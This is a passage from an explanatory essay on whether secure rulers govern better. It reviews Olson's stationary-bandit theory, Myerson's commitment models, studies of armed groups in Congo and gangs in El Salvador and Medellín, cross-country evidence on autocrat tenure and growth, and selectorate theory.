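In the same model, the effect of a ruler's risk of removal depends on its cause. If rivals may overthrow him whatever he does, he has less to lose by stealing, and people invest less. They invest more if citizens can remove him for stealing, because he then has more to lose. Olson's argument about time horizons covers the danger from rivals. Making a ruler impossible to remove would end that danger, but it would also end the threat from citizens that discourages him from stealing.

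### Tying the ruler's hands

If reputation is not enough, a country can try to make the ruler's promises binding. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England did this after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the opponents of King James II replaced him with William and Mary. They pointed out that a rule has different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he can't. To protect their wealth from confiscation, the winners of 1688 set up institutions that made the government's commitment to property rights believable. North and Weingast's evidence came from the capital markets, including how much the government could borrow.

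Olson attributed the same events to a balance of power. England's civil wars had left no faction strong enough to defeat all the others, so none had reason to let the new monarchs become autocrats. The safest choice for each was a parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. On this account, property became safer mainly because several groups could resist the Crown, rather than because the monarchs were patient.

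Critics have questioned how much the new rules could guarantee. The political scientist David Stasavage objected in 2002 that the effect of a veto depends on what happens when nobody agrees to a change. Parliament could stop the king from repudiating a debt, but lenders also needed it to be willing to vote for the taxes to repay them. North and Weingast also explain the reforms by the winners' desire to protect their own wealth, so their argument gives people without a voice in Parliament much less reason to feel safe.

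Myerson (2008) showed in *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* that a selfish ruler may even choose to make himself easier to remove. Suppose investors could bring in capital worth 100, from which the ruler would collect 4 a year after they received their normal return. He discounts the future at 5 percent a year, so this income is worth 80 to him, while seizing the capital and selling it abroad is worth 100. Investors can foresee the seizure, so they stay away and he gets nothing.

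Now suppose he allows enough free speech and political organization that an attempted seizure would bring him down three times in ten. Seizing the capital is then worth only 70. The freedom also puts him at risk, because a false accusation could bring him down too. If such scandals break out once in fifty years on average, and three in ten of them bring him down, he discounts the future at 5.6 percent instead of 5. The income from honest rule is then worth about 71, slightly more than seizure, so investors can safely come in. Allowing this freedom shortens his expected rule, but both he and the investors gain from it. Myerson found that a ruler with a large independent income accepts less of this risk, because he has more to lose in a false scandal.

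*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) uses a second model to apply the same reasoning to the captains who fight to put a leader in power. They know he will be tempted to cheat them after he has won. In the paper's numerical example, a ruler takes in 90 a year, and a challenger with 30 captains appears every five years on average. To match the challenger, the ruler must pay 30 captains 2.5 a year each, or 75 of his 90. Keeping his promise to them is worth 100 to him over time. If they can punish cheating only by deserting him at the next challenge, cheating is worth 360, since he keeps the full 90 a year until then. The captains can work this out beforehand, so nobody supports him.

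He can solve the problem by gathering them in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them and can depose him together if he cheats one. He then gains nothing by cheating, so they can trust him, which makes him stronger.

Such a body may not keep its power. Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorized their own courtiers, who were too suspicious to act together. He treats these as exceptional cases in which early supporters misjudged their leader. Even if he is right, their mistake left them without protection once the leader had secured his hold on power. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes those members potential challengers.

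The court also protects only the subjects its members care to protect. If the captains regard a group of subjects as outsiders, the ruler can rob them without losing the captains' trust. He has to respect the constitution if the captains would treat a breach of it as a betrayal of themselves. He submits to their judgment because he expects to need them in a fight. If he expected no more challengers, he would have no reason to pay them or to let them keep the power to depose him.

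## Do armed groups treat people better once their hold is secure?

Rebel groups and gangs offer a close test of Olson's argument. They take territory by force, as his bandits do, and their hold on it can change within months, so researchers can compare how the same people behave when they expect to stay and when they don't.

Simply comparing groups that stay put with groups that move around would be misleading, because they differ in other ways too. In *Roving Bandits?*, Beardsley, Gleditsch and Lo measured how far the fighting between African governments and rebels moved from year to year. In almost a quarter of cases, the fighting covered less than 1 percent of the previous year's battle zone. It moved most when the rebels had no ties to a local ethnic group and were much weaker than the government. The Sudan People's Liberation Army had tens of thousands of troops and a homeland to fight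 for, and it stayed in the south of Sudan. The Lord's Resistance Army of Uganda had a few thousand at most and little local support, and it moved across several borders, looting villages for supplies. If a settled group treats villagers well, it may be because it expects to tax them for years, or because the villagers are its fighters' own people. Separating these two explanations requires an outside event that changes a group's prospects without changing who its members are.

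### Mineral prices in eastern Congo

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used two jumps in mineral prices to study when armed groups settle down and begin to tax. Congo's central government lost control of much of the east in the 1990s, and by 2017 more than a hundred armed groups were active there. Some came close to running states. One took a census so that it could tax 38,480 adults in 108 villages, and set its 10 percent tax on businesses to compete with the Congolese state's rate.

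The first jump was in coltan, an ore used in electronics. In 2000 Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 would go on sale for Christmas, and processing firms rushed to buy the ore. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The second jump was in gold, which rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Coltan is easier for an armed group to tax than gold because it is harder to hide. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, along paths that an armed group can block. A gold miner finds 10 grams at most on a typical day and can hide or swallow it.

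No government had records of what armed groups did in these places, so ten surveyors reconstructed what happened in 239 villages and their 411 mines, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village, interviewing households in private and checking the answers against those of local people they had trained to compile the village's history. Memories of who ruled a village fifteen years earlier are bound to contain errors, but villagers had little reason to make errors that followed world mineral prices.

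Sánchez de la Sierra compared each place with itself in other years and with places without the mineral in the same year, so the general course of the war can't explain a change that happened only where there was coltan. He used American prices because armed groups could influence local prices. Congo's share of world gold output was far too small to affect the price, and the coltan spike came from speculation abroad. Before 2000, the places with coltan followed much the same trend as the others.

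The higher coltan price first led to fighting. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with about 25 points in gold areas. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, set up customs posts on the paths and guarded the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out. When the gold price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the miners' earnings. These villages were on average a ten-hour walk from the mine. The groups sold work permits for the mines, taxed the food markets and set up tax offices.

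This supports Olson's claim that armed men will supply order where they can live off it. It also suggests they supply only as much order as their income requires. When the coltan price rose, groups closed tax offices and courts in the villages attached to coltan mines, apparently because their men were more useful at the customs posts.

### Who gained from the bandits' rule?

Sánchez de la Sierra measured how well households were doing with an index that combined cattle purchases, weddings (which require a costly payment for the bride) and migration into the village. He compared villages under each kind of armed ruler with villages that had none. Households were better off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the index usually varies, under Congolese militias. They were better off by about a third of a standard deviation under units of the Congolese army, which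 ran protection rackets of their own. They gained nothing measurable under outside groups, most of which represented the interests of foreign ethnic groups.

Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper, so Sánchez de la Sierra also used the 2003 peace agreement, under which many of the groups withdrew. Comparing villages that had a militia in 2002 with villages that had no ruler, he estimated a larger gain from militia rule, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and again found no gain from the main outside group. This method can't be applied to the army's units, which the same agreement created, so the result for the army is less certain. In a 2017 summary of an earlier version of the study, he reported gains under local militias only. The militias' advantage was over wartime anarchy, and other villages caught up once the war had ended.

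Olson's theory doesn't predict this difference between rulers. Outside groups guarded the mines in 62 percent of the years they ruled, about as often as the militias did, so the people under them had some protection but gained nothing from it. These groups resemble the ruler in the earlier example who finds a better tax, makes the country richer and keeps all of the gain.

Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias and the army care somewhat about the population. The evidence fits this only partly, because the benefit came from larger regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases. Village militias, which local people formed and usually regarded as legitimate, brought no clear gain. He suggests that they were too weak to protect anybody. If so, people need a ruler strong enough to keep other armed groups out who also has some reason, beyond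 revenue, to leave them a share.

### A rebel group that loses its villages

A higher mineral price gives an armed group more to tax but also attracts rivals who may drive the group out, so the price study can't isolate the effect of a longer time horizon. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating it in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by studying rebels who suddenly lost the ability to tax.

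The rebels were the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR). The group grew out of Rwandan forces that had carried out the 1994 genocide, and the Becker Friedman Institute, in a summary of the research, calls it one of the most brutal in eastern Congo. From 2005, however, it ruled most of Basile, a remote chiefdom in the province of South Kivu, much as Olson's stationary bandit would. It levied a poll tax in nearly all its villages, charged tolls and ran courts. A household paid about $65 a year, probably between 7 and 11 percent of its income. Armed groups attacked about 6 percent of these villages in a given year, half the rate elsewhere. Some chiefs had asked the FDLR to station fighters in their villages. During the same period, the FDLR pillaged villages it did not control.

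In March 2009, the Congolese army and the United Nations began Operation Kimia II, with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR rebels. By December, the FDLR had left the targeted villages in Basile without a fight. It regrouped in a nearby forest, and the army had too few soldiers in the area to guard the villages it had taken. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile are unlikely to have prompted the operation.

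Henn and colleagues compared villages that the FDLR had ruled in 2008 with other villages in the region, before and after the operation. The chance that the FDLR would attack one of its former villages in a given year had been about 7 percent and rose by 24 percentage points. Attacks by other armed groups did not increase. The table shows how this affected the villagers.

| In a village the FDLR had ruled | Before Kimia II | After Kimia II (estimated) |
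|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of kidnapping | 6 percent | 30 percent |
| Yearly chance of plunder | 8 percent | 26 percent |
| Yearly chance of rape | 4 percent | 14 percent |
| Village's yearly tax | $17,902 | $10,620 |
| Average household's yearly loss to tax and theft together | $67 | $43 |

The yearly risk thus rose by 24 percentage points for kidnapping, 18 for plunder and 10 for rape. (These figures come from the study's results section. Its introduction swaps the last two.) The attacks continued for four to five years. According to former fighters, they stopped because the army had finally secured the area, and the rebels moved to another province. The tax cut was permanent, although the remaining taxes now went informally to state officers.

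Villagers were less safe after the operation, but they lost about a third less to armed men, even counting what the rebels stole. The settled rebels had therefore collected more than the roving ones, with much less violence. Henn and colleagues point out that the operation made villagers better off only if $24 a year per household was enough to compensate them for the added risk of rape, plunder and kidnapping.

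### Why did the rebels turn to pillage?

A villager interviewed in 2013 gave an explanation very close to Olson's. He said armed men who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

The sums support him. An average pillage brought in goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village yielded about $1,490 a month. If pillaging a village meant giving up all further tax from it, a group would do better to leave it alone as long as it expected to stay for at least

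5,465 ÷ 1,490 = 3.7 months.

Pillage may not destroy the whole tax base. If it cut future tax by only a tenth, the group would have to expect to stay about three years for sparing the village to bring in more than pillaging it. In both cases the time needed is much shorter than the twenty years or more needed to protect the mill in the earlier example, because raiders can carry off only a small part of what a village is worth.

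Revenge is the obvious alternative explanation, since the villagers now lived under the rebels' enemy. Henn and colleagues found several reasons to reject it as the main motive:

- According to the villagers, pillage accounted for about 90 percent of the rise in attacks. Attacks meant as punishment accounted for less than a fifth (an attack could have more than one motive), and attempts to retake villages did not increase at all.
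- The rebels did not single out officials, militia fighters or the chief's relatives, whom they had most reason to punish. They robbed richer households, which they identified through spies.
- They avoided the army. When soldiers were stationed in a village, the rebels nearly always came at night.
- Twenty-two FDLR members described 51 attacks to the researchers, and 42 of these had been for pillage.

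The FDLR's leaders did order attacks on civilians at the time, presumably to pressure the government, but that campaign was brief and far from Basile.

Poverty is harder to rule out as a cause, because the rebels had lost most of their income and still needed food. Henn and colleagues reasoned that poorer rebels would rob any village within reach, yet attacks rose only in villages where the FDLR now seldom collected anything. They conclude that the shorter horizon explains at least part of the change. That seems fair, although their original survey covered only 18 villages in Basile, which is too few to show how much it explains. The case is still unusually good evidence for Olson, because the attackers were often the same men as before. Some victims had lived beside them for years and knew them by name.

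The Congolese government had tried a different method a few years earlier. Under the 2003 Sun City peace agreement between Congolese factions, rebels gave up territory in return for places in the national army. Within three years, the share of affected villages they held fell from 90 percent to less than 10. Violence had risen after Kimia II, but here the share of villages that suffered any fell from 30 percent to under 10. These rebels had also lost their villages, but they had been given another living and were no longer hiding in a forest. The comparison is loose, since the groups and the period were different. New armed groups later multiplied and parts of the army mutinied, probably in part because the agreement had shown that rebellion could lead to a post.

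### A truce between gangs in El Salvador

If armed groups take too much because their hold is insecure, a truce with their rivals might lead them to take less. Brown, Montero and colleagues tested this in *Market Structure and Extortion* (2024), which studied El Salvador, where two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, made most of their money from extortion. In March 2016, the gangs unexpectedly agreed to stop invading each other's territory. The country's murder rate, the highest in the world in 2015, then fell by nearly half.

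A large wholesale company gave Brown and colleagues its records of more than 50,000 extortion payments, which averaged about $8. Gang members stopped the company's trucks near its customers' shops, and the drivers phoned its security team, which confirmed and recorded the amount. The researchers compared municipalities where the two gangs had been fighting with municipalities where one gang already had control and a truce should therefore have changed little.

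Extortion rose by 20 to 25 percent in the formerly contested areas, relative to the others. The company passed on much of the cost. Retail prices of medicines rose by 8 percent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that require regular medication rose by 9 percent. Before the truce, gangs had taken more where they competed, but this doesn't show that competition caused the higher extortion, because gangs also fight hardest over the places that are worth most to them.

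Brown and colleagues' explanation is that a gang at war needs its members at the border of its territory and collecting payments is dangerous, so peace lets it charge the monopoly price. This is compatible with the stationary bandit model, in which security leads a ruler to take less only if he was taking more than the amount that maximizes revenue. These gangs seem to have been taking less than that.

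As in Basile, the more secure arrangement involved fewer attacks and higher payments. Many Salvadorans may well have thought the truce was worth the higher payments, given how many lives it saved. However, much of the killing had been between gangs, and there were signs that gangs threatened people more often after the truce. The payment data also come from one company, so they are weak evidence of what street vendors paid.

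### Why do gangs in Medellín keep order?

In Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, more than 350 small gangs occupy nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. Most of them punish thieves and settle quarrels between neighbours for a fee. The city also has a well-funded government, which should leave the gangs little to do. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) asked whether more policing drives the gangs out.

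The researchers made use of new district borders that the city drew in 1987. Each district's police and dispute services worked from their own headquarters, so some blocks happened to end up farther from these services than similar blocks across the new border. The difference began to matter as the city almost tripled its police per resident over the following decades. In 2019, the researchers surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

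Residents reported 23 percent more gang rule on blocks 400 metres closer to the state's headquarters. In an earlier version of the study, an experiment that intensified city services in some neighbourhoods for two years also did not reduce gang rule.

Gang leaders explained in interviews that they make much of their money from drugs, and that a quiet neighbourhood gives the police fewer reasons to visit. Some of the survey evidence supports this explanation, since gangs governed more near the police only where drug sales were potentially most profitable. The leaders also believed that governing well made residents loyal, but there was no sign of this in the survey. In the areas with the most potential drug profit, residents regarded the gangs as less legitimate even though the gangs governed more.

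These gangs therefore keep order for nearly the opposite of Olson's reason. They protect residents because the police threaten a business that has little to do with what residents produce, and a gang that felt safe from the police might not protect them. Blattman and colleagues suggest this may be why the Salvadoran gangs, which have almost no retail drug trade to protect, provide little order. However, the survey measured how much the gangs governed, not whether residents were better off for it.

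### From villages and gangs to states

All of these groups were secure only by the standards of war and crime. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) records 249 periods of armed-group control in 106 Congolese villages, lasting four years on average. Kimia II is evidence that taking away even a horizon this short can turn taxation into pillage. It doesn't show whether a president with forty years ahead of him treats people better than one with ten. In Grossman and Noh's model, security beyond a certain point does not by itself help subjects, and nothing in the Congolese evidence contradicts that.

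Armed groups also face limits that a state may not. People can leave a village more easily than a country, and they do. Sánchez de la Sierra counts new arrivals as a sign that a village is doing well. A group that treats people badly may lose taxpayers to its neighbours, whereas a state can close its borders. Every group in these studies also had rivals or a government nearby that might remove it, so the studies don't test how rulers behave when nobody can challenge them.

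The conduct the researchers measured is also basic. They asked whether armed men robbed, kidnapped, guarded a mine or settled a dispute. A government could do well on all of these and still neglect its schools or jail its critics.

One pattern from the Congolese villages may apply more directly to states. Armed groups often began by ruling through the customary chief, who collected taxes and judged disputes for them, especially when he had more influence over the villagers than they did. The longer a group stayed, the more it took over these tasks itself. Since a chief can side with his people against the group, a longer stay may have weakened the one local figure who could have helped the villagers resist, even as it gave the group more reason to preserve the village.

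## Do countries do better under rulers who stay for a long time?

The Congolese rebels turned to pillage after they lost villages they had been taxing for years. If national rulers respond to security in the same way, countries should do better under rulers who expect to stay for decades. Several studies have looked for this pattern across countries, one using data going back to 1858. But nobody recorded how long those rulers expected to stay, so researchers usually count the years a ruler has already served.

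### Time served and time remaining

Suppose an officer seizes power at 40. In his first year, rivals are plotting against him and he expects to last about three more years. By 55 he has jailed them and expects another twenty-five. At 80, after forty years in power, he can expect perhaps five more. His years in power are therefore a good guide to how much longer he expects to rule in the first half of his career, but a misleading one in the second.

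It may be a poor guide on average at every stage. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) found that the tenures of rulers in Africa and the Near East roughly fit a constant 89 percent chance of surviving each year. If every ruler faced those odds, one in his twentieth year would have as much time ahead of him as one in his second, about eight years on average. (Those odds are below the 95 percent needed to protect the mill in the earlier example.)

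A second difficulty is that economic growth can keep rulers in power. Suppose ten dictators take power and their countries' growth depends entirely on luck. If the five unlucky ones soon fall, the survivors will have both long tenures and good growth, even though their staying in power did nothing for the economy. Rizio and Skali (2020) point out in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* that this kind of selection makes autocrats look better for the economy than they are. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since the weak institutions that let a ruler stay in office may hold back the economy whoever governs.

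### Do durable autocracies do better?

Olson tested his theory in 1996 with Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack. According to *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025), the four compared autocrats' time in power with several signs of secure property rights. One was the share of a country's money held in banks and other institutions rather than as cash, which should be higher where people trust contracts. They concluded that autocrats with long tenures were likely to achieve better outcomes. Secure property rights are the right kind of outcome to study, because Olson's argument concerns confiscation first and growth second. But the four used time in power as a proxy for a long horizon, so both difficulties apply.

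*On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth* (Grier and Munger, 2006) studies growth in 134 countries between 1950 and 2003. In autocracies, growth rose quickly over a regime's first twenty years, levelled off, and began to fall after about thirty-five. In other countries, it rose slowly for about a century. Growth in a new autocracy was almost a percentage point a year lower than in other countries. That gap nearly closed within thirty years and then kept widening.

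Olson would expect the first part of this curve if rulers become more secure as their regimes settle. The later decline could reflect the problem of succession, which Olson thought would eventually shorten any autocracy's horizon. However, Grier and Munger measured the regime's age, not the ruler's tenure. Mexico's ruling party held power for most of the twentieth century while its presidents left after six years, so a new president could lead a regime that was decades old.

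Grier and Munger's results could also have other explanations. They compared countries with one another instead of following each country through time, because many had kept the same type of government throughout. The autocracies that lasted thirty years may have had advantages from the start. They also dropped about 210 country-years of political transition, which may include some of the damage that collapsing regimes cause.

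A ruler's age may be a better clue to his time horizon than his tenure, because he can't change it and it limits how long he can stay. Millemaci and his co-authors report that Jong-A-Pin and Mierau found in 2022 that economic growth slows as autocrats age. A shortening horizon could be the reason, but so could illness or advisers who have learned to withhold bad news. If the horizon is the reason, growth should slow less under a ruler who expects his child to succeed him.

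### Long-serving dictators in Africa and the Near East

Papaioannou and van Zanden found nearly the opposite of what Olson and his colleagues had. They studied 58 countries between 1960 and 2009, when 40 rulers lasted more than twenty years. Each additional year a ruler spent in office was associated with annual growth 0.13 percentage points lower. At that rate, annual growth in a ruler's twentieth year would be about 2.5 points lower than in his first, a difference larger than the sample's average growth of 1.6 percent.

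Inflation also rose with time in office, and political institutions deteriorated. Twenty to twenty-five years under one ruler was associated with a drop of about one point on a scale from −10 (the strongest autocracies) to 10 (the strongest democracies).

Papaioannou and van Zanden offer two explanations. The first, from Olson, is that a dictator turns from a stationary bandit into a roving one as his time runs out. The second is what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. People are afraid to bring a powerful ruler bad news, so he can't tell who is loyal or how his policies are working. He gradually removes the independent members of the team that brought him to power and relies on relatives, and his decisions get worse.

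The second explanation, isolation, fits their data better. If a ruler's chance of surviving the year is about the same however long he has served, then time horizons don't shrink on average as tenures lengthen. But isolation could grow every year, and it would harm even a ruler who was certain to stay, since he needs accurate information to pursue even his own interests.

The pattern has exceptions. In oil-producing countries, long rule was associated with worse institutions but not with slower growth, perhaps because growth depended more on oil prices than on anything the ruler did. Growth also declined little or not at all under long-serving rulers in countries with a long history of statehood. Papaioannou and van Zanden had expected this, reasoning that older states such as Egypt and Ethiopia may have stronger institutions to constrain a ruler.

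Their illustrations suggest that many dictators do fairly well at first and badly later. They could not usefully estimate an early rise and a later fall together, so their statistics don't establish this cycle. They also treated time in office as unaffected by growth. This would have hidden some of the harm of long rule if poor growth tends to remove rulers, but exaggerated it if rulers can entrench themselves more easily in stagnant countries.

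The result may not hold outside the region. When Papaioannou and van Zanden added Latin America, the yearly loss of growth fell from 0.13 points to 0.09. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) included leaders' time in office as a check in *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of countries around the world between 1960 and 2010. In all seven versions of their calculation, an extra year in office went with 0.01 to 0.03 percent higher income per person, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. Their sample included democracies and they were not trying to explain the effect of tenure, so this does not refute the African result. But it makes it hard to believe that long rule in itself has a large effect, good or bad, everywhere.

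### How much growth can a ruler take credit for?

Individual successes, such as Lee Kuan Yew's long government of Singapore, are weak evidence for permanent rule, though its supporters often cite them. Some autocrats would preside over fast growth even if none of them affected it. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, yearly growth typically differs from its average by almost 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). If each year's growth were independent of the others, a ruler's average over nine years would often be about 3 points above or below normal by chance alone.

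Rizio and Skali therefore asked whether there are more successful autocrats than chance would produce. They used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and compared average growth under each ruler with the average for all countries and years. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5 percent of them should appear exceptionally good by the usual statistical test, and another 2.5 percent exceptionally bad.

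| Autocrats | Number | Exceptionally good for growth | Exceptionally bad for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | – | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| All with more than one year in power | 661 | 3.3 percent | 6.8 percent |
| More than five years in power | 327 | 4.0 percent | 7.6 percent |
| More than ten years in power | 189 | 2.1 percent | 5.8 percent |

The share of good autocrats was not clearly above chance in any of these groups. Of the 189 who lasted more than ten years, only four qualified as good, while eleven were exceptionally bad. With so few rulers, that excess of bad ones falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but there is no sign that staying longer made success more common. When Rizio and Skali allowed for each ruler's estimated chance of losing office, the results for autocrats as a whole looked worse, with 1.6 percent good and 15.5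 percent bad.

Leaving out each ruler's final two years hardly changed the share of bad autocrats, which was 6.4 percent. This tested whether a last round of looting explained the bad records, as Olson's theory might suggest. But a ruler may not see his fall coming, so the result is only weak evidence that a short horizon wasn't to blame. Growth in the five or ten years after the few good autocrats took power was not significantly different from growth before, so they seem to have inherited their success.

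Rizio and Skali note that their method can't distinguish a kind ruler from a selfish one who finds growth profitable. Their results are therefore evidence against either kind of ruler being a common source of exceptional growth. But the results don't directly test Olson's theory, because the worldwide average includes democracies, which he also expected to do better.

William Easterly and Steven Pennings were even more sceptical about giving rulers credit. Their method, which Rizio and Skali summarize, discounts a leader's apparent effect to allow for chance, and they concluded that leaders are largely unimportant for growth. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had earlier found that growth changed after autocrats died in office but not after democratic leaders did. Both findings can be right, because autocrats may matter on average even if nobody can reliably tell which of them helped. In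 that case, a country choosing a permanent ruler could not rely on a candidate's growth record to show that he would rule well.

### Do any autocracies excel at health and education?

Growth rates vary much more among autocracies than among democracies. One explanation is that some autocrats care about their people's long-term welfare while others only steal. Another is that all autocrats are selfish but some happen to benefit from growth. Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that a ruler who cared would also pursue goals that profit him less, such as schooling, health care and careful government. If caring rulers explain the fast-growing autocracies, some autocracies should also stand out in these areas.

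They built a score for what they call long-term benevolence from the ratings of the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks experts to assess countries' political institutions. Three of the six ratings concern public services:

- how equally people can get a good basic education
- how equally people can get good basic health care
- how far public spending goes to everyone and not to favoured groups.

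The other three measure whether leaders give reasons for important changes, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The score captures what the six have in common, about two-thirds of their total variation. Millemaci and colleagues calculated it for each country and decade from 1960 to 2019, which gave them 291 decades of stable democracy and 450 of stable autocracy.

Growth varied almost twice as much among the autocracies as among the democracies, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.8 points respectively. Equality of health care and education varied slightly less among the autocracies. Whatever score one chooses as a threshold, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded it, even without the high-income countries. After adjusting for differences such as geography, religion and legal tradition, the democracies' average was still 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations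 higher, depending on the decade.

In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers, and it came twentieth. Nineteen of the twenty lowest scorers were autocracies, including Turkmenistan, Bangladesh and Cambodia, where income per person grew by more than 5 percent a year. A ruler's interest in growth evidently need not extend to his people's health or schooling. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that the fast growth of some autocracies probably came from self-interest, but they reached this conclusion by rejecting other explanations and did not measure any ruler's interests. Luck or inflated statistics could also explain some of the growth.

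Democracies can be expected to score well on giving reasons and listening to opponents, but they still came out ahead when Millemaci and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the three ratings of public services. There is less evidence that this narrower score measures what it should, because a rise in the full score tends to come before a rise in public investment, while a rise in the narrower one does not. This may not matter much, since in McGuire's model a selfish ruler can invest more than a benevolent one.

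Selection is harder to rule out. The societies most likely to produce far-sighted autocrats may have become democracies, in which case the remaining autocracies would make autocracy look worse than it has to be. Millemaci and colleagues concede that such selection could explain their result, but argue that it would have to be strong.

The study's main gap as a test of Olson's theory is that it does not separate secure autocrats from insecure ones. If the autocracies with the safest rulers scored well, a long horizon might still matter for health and education. But the 450 decades must include many in which a ruler felt safe. If security were enough to make a selfish ruler provide for his people's long-term welfare, more of those decades should be near the top.

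### Long rule or concentrated power?

Rulers who stay for decades often gather more power, so some of the apparent effect of long rule may come from that power. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu divided autocracies into personalist ones, where one person or a small elite rules with little restraint, and institutionalized ones, where a party, an army command or a legislature limits the ruler. Zaire under Mobutu was personalist, and Singapore under the People's Action Party is institutionalized. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

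Personalist countries might grow slowly for reasons unrelated to their rulers. To reduce this problem, Blattman and colleagues looked at how income changed when a country moved from one type of government to another. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, worldwide events and the country's income in the previous four years. They also tried six ways of deciding which autocracies are personalist.

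| Basis for calling an autocracy personalist | Difference in income in the first year, compared with other autocracies |
|---|---|
| The ruler holds many posts, appoints relatives and is free of party and army control | 1.0 percent lower |
| Few or no branches of government can veto a change of policy | 0.9 percent lower |
| Researchers class the regime as wholly or partly personalist | 0.6 percent lower, but not clearly different from zero |
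| The ruler dominates the party and the security forces | no clear difference |
| The executive faces few institutional constraints | no clear difference |
| Experts rate legal checks on the executive as weak | no clear difference |

Institutionalized autocracies did not differ clearly from democracies using any of the six measures of personalist rule. Personalist autocracies did clearly worse than democracies, but only using two of the measures. The measures also often differ in which regimes they classify as personalist, including China under Mao. The case for a penalty for personalist rule would be much weaker if better measures of a ruler's power gave results like those in the last three rows of the table.

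Cause and effect could also be reversed. A ruler who sees a crisis coming may seize more power to survive it, and the slump that follows will look like the result of personal rule. Controlling for past income helps only if the downturn began before the ruler seized more power.

This finding does not fit Olson's theory well. If a sole ruler's stake in the country were the best protection an autocracy could offer, personalist regimes should do at least as well as those where the ruler shares power. Myerson's model, in which captains can depose their leader, fits better because it predicts that a restrained ruler can make promises people believe. On the first measure in the table, personalist regimes had less private investment, as this explanation would predict, and more riots. On the second, they instead had fewer children in school, more child deaths and a higher risk of civil war.

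Olson's defenders could reply that personalist rulers are less secure and so have more reason to steal. Blattman and colleagues list shorter horizons as a possible cause. Controlling for time in office barely reduced the penalty on the first measure, from 0.99 percent to 0.95 percent, but time in office doesn't measure how long a ruler has left. A better test would compare personalist and institutionalized rulers who faced the same risk of removal. If the penalty vanished, insecurity would be the likely cause, and making a personalist ruler more secure might help his subjects.

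Following one ruler over time avoids some of these problems, because his character stays the same while his power changes. Nyrup (2020) did this in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, using new data on the members of governments. He found that economic results were better under the same dictator when a strong ruling elite or an organized civil society constrained him, and that development was worse as he became more powerful. Only constrained autocrats tended to lose office after a severe recession, so an unconstrained ruler's long tenure is poor evidence that he governed well.

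Nyrup found that both kinds of constraint went with better economic results, but only pressure from civil society went with improvements in infant mortality and school enrolment. He also studied the 2005 Tulip Revolution in Kyrgyzstan, in which protesters drove out the president, by comparing the country with a weighted combination of others that had resembled it beforehand. Kyrgyzstan did not become a democracy, but the new government spent more on health care and education after the uprising had shown that a ruler could be removed. One country can't establish a general rule.

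## Which matters more, a ruler's time horizon or the number of supporters he needs?

Kyrgyzstan's new leaders can hardly have expected to rule for long after such an uprising, so a long horizon doesn't explain their extra spending. Selectorate theory offers an explanation for results like this. It holds that a ruler's policies depend mainly on how many people he has to keep on his side. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory around 2000. Like Olson, they assume that rulers are selfish, but in their theory a ruler wants above all to stay in office and always has a rival.

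### Two numbers that describe a government

In *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters a leader must keep to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was nearly the whole adult population, because almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to influence, but the winning coalition was small. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also let every adult vote, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. An elected leader, by contrast, needs the support of a large share of the voters.

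A leader can reward his coalition with public goods or with private goods, such as money, posts or permission to take bribes, which go only to chosen supporters. Suppose he has a million coins a year to spend, and spending it all on courts and clean water would give every resident benefits worth 1,000 coins. If he needs 10 supporters, he can instead give each of them 100,000 coins, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 10,000, the same budget comes to only 100 coins each, and they will prefer the courts and water. Public goods become the better offer once he needs more than 1,000 supporters. They also benefit residents outside the coalition, even if he doesn't care about them.

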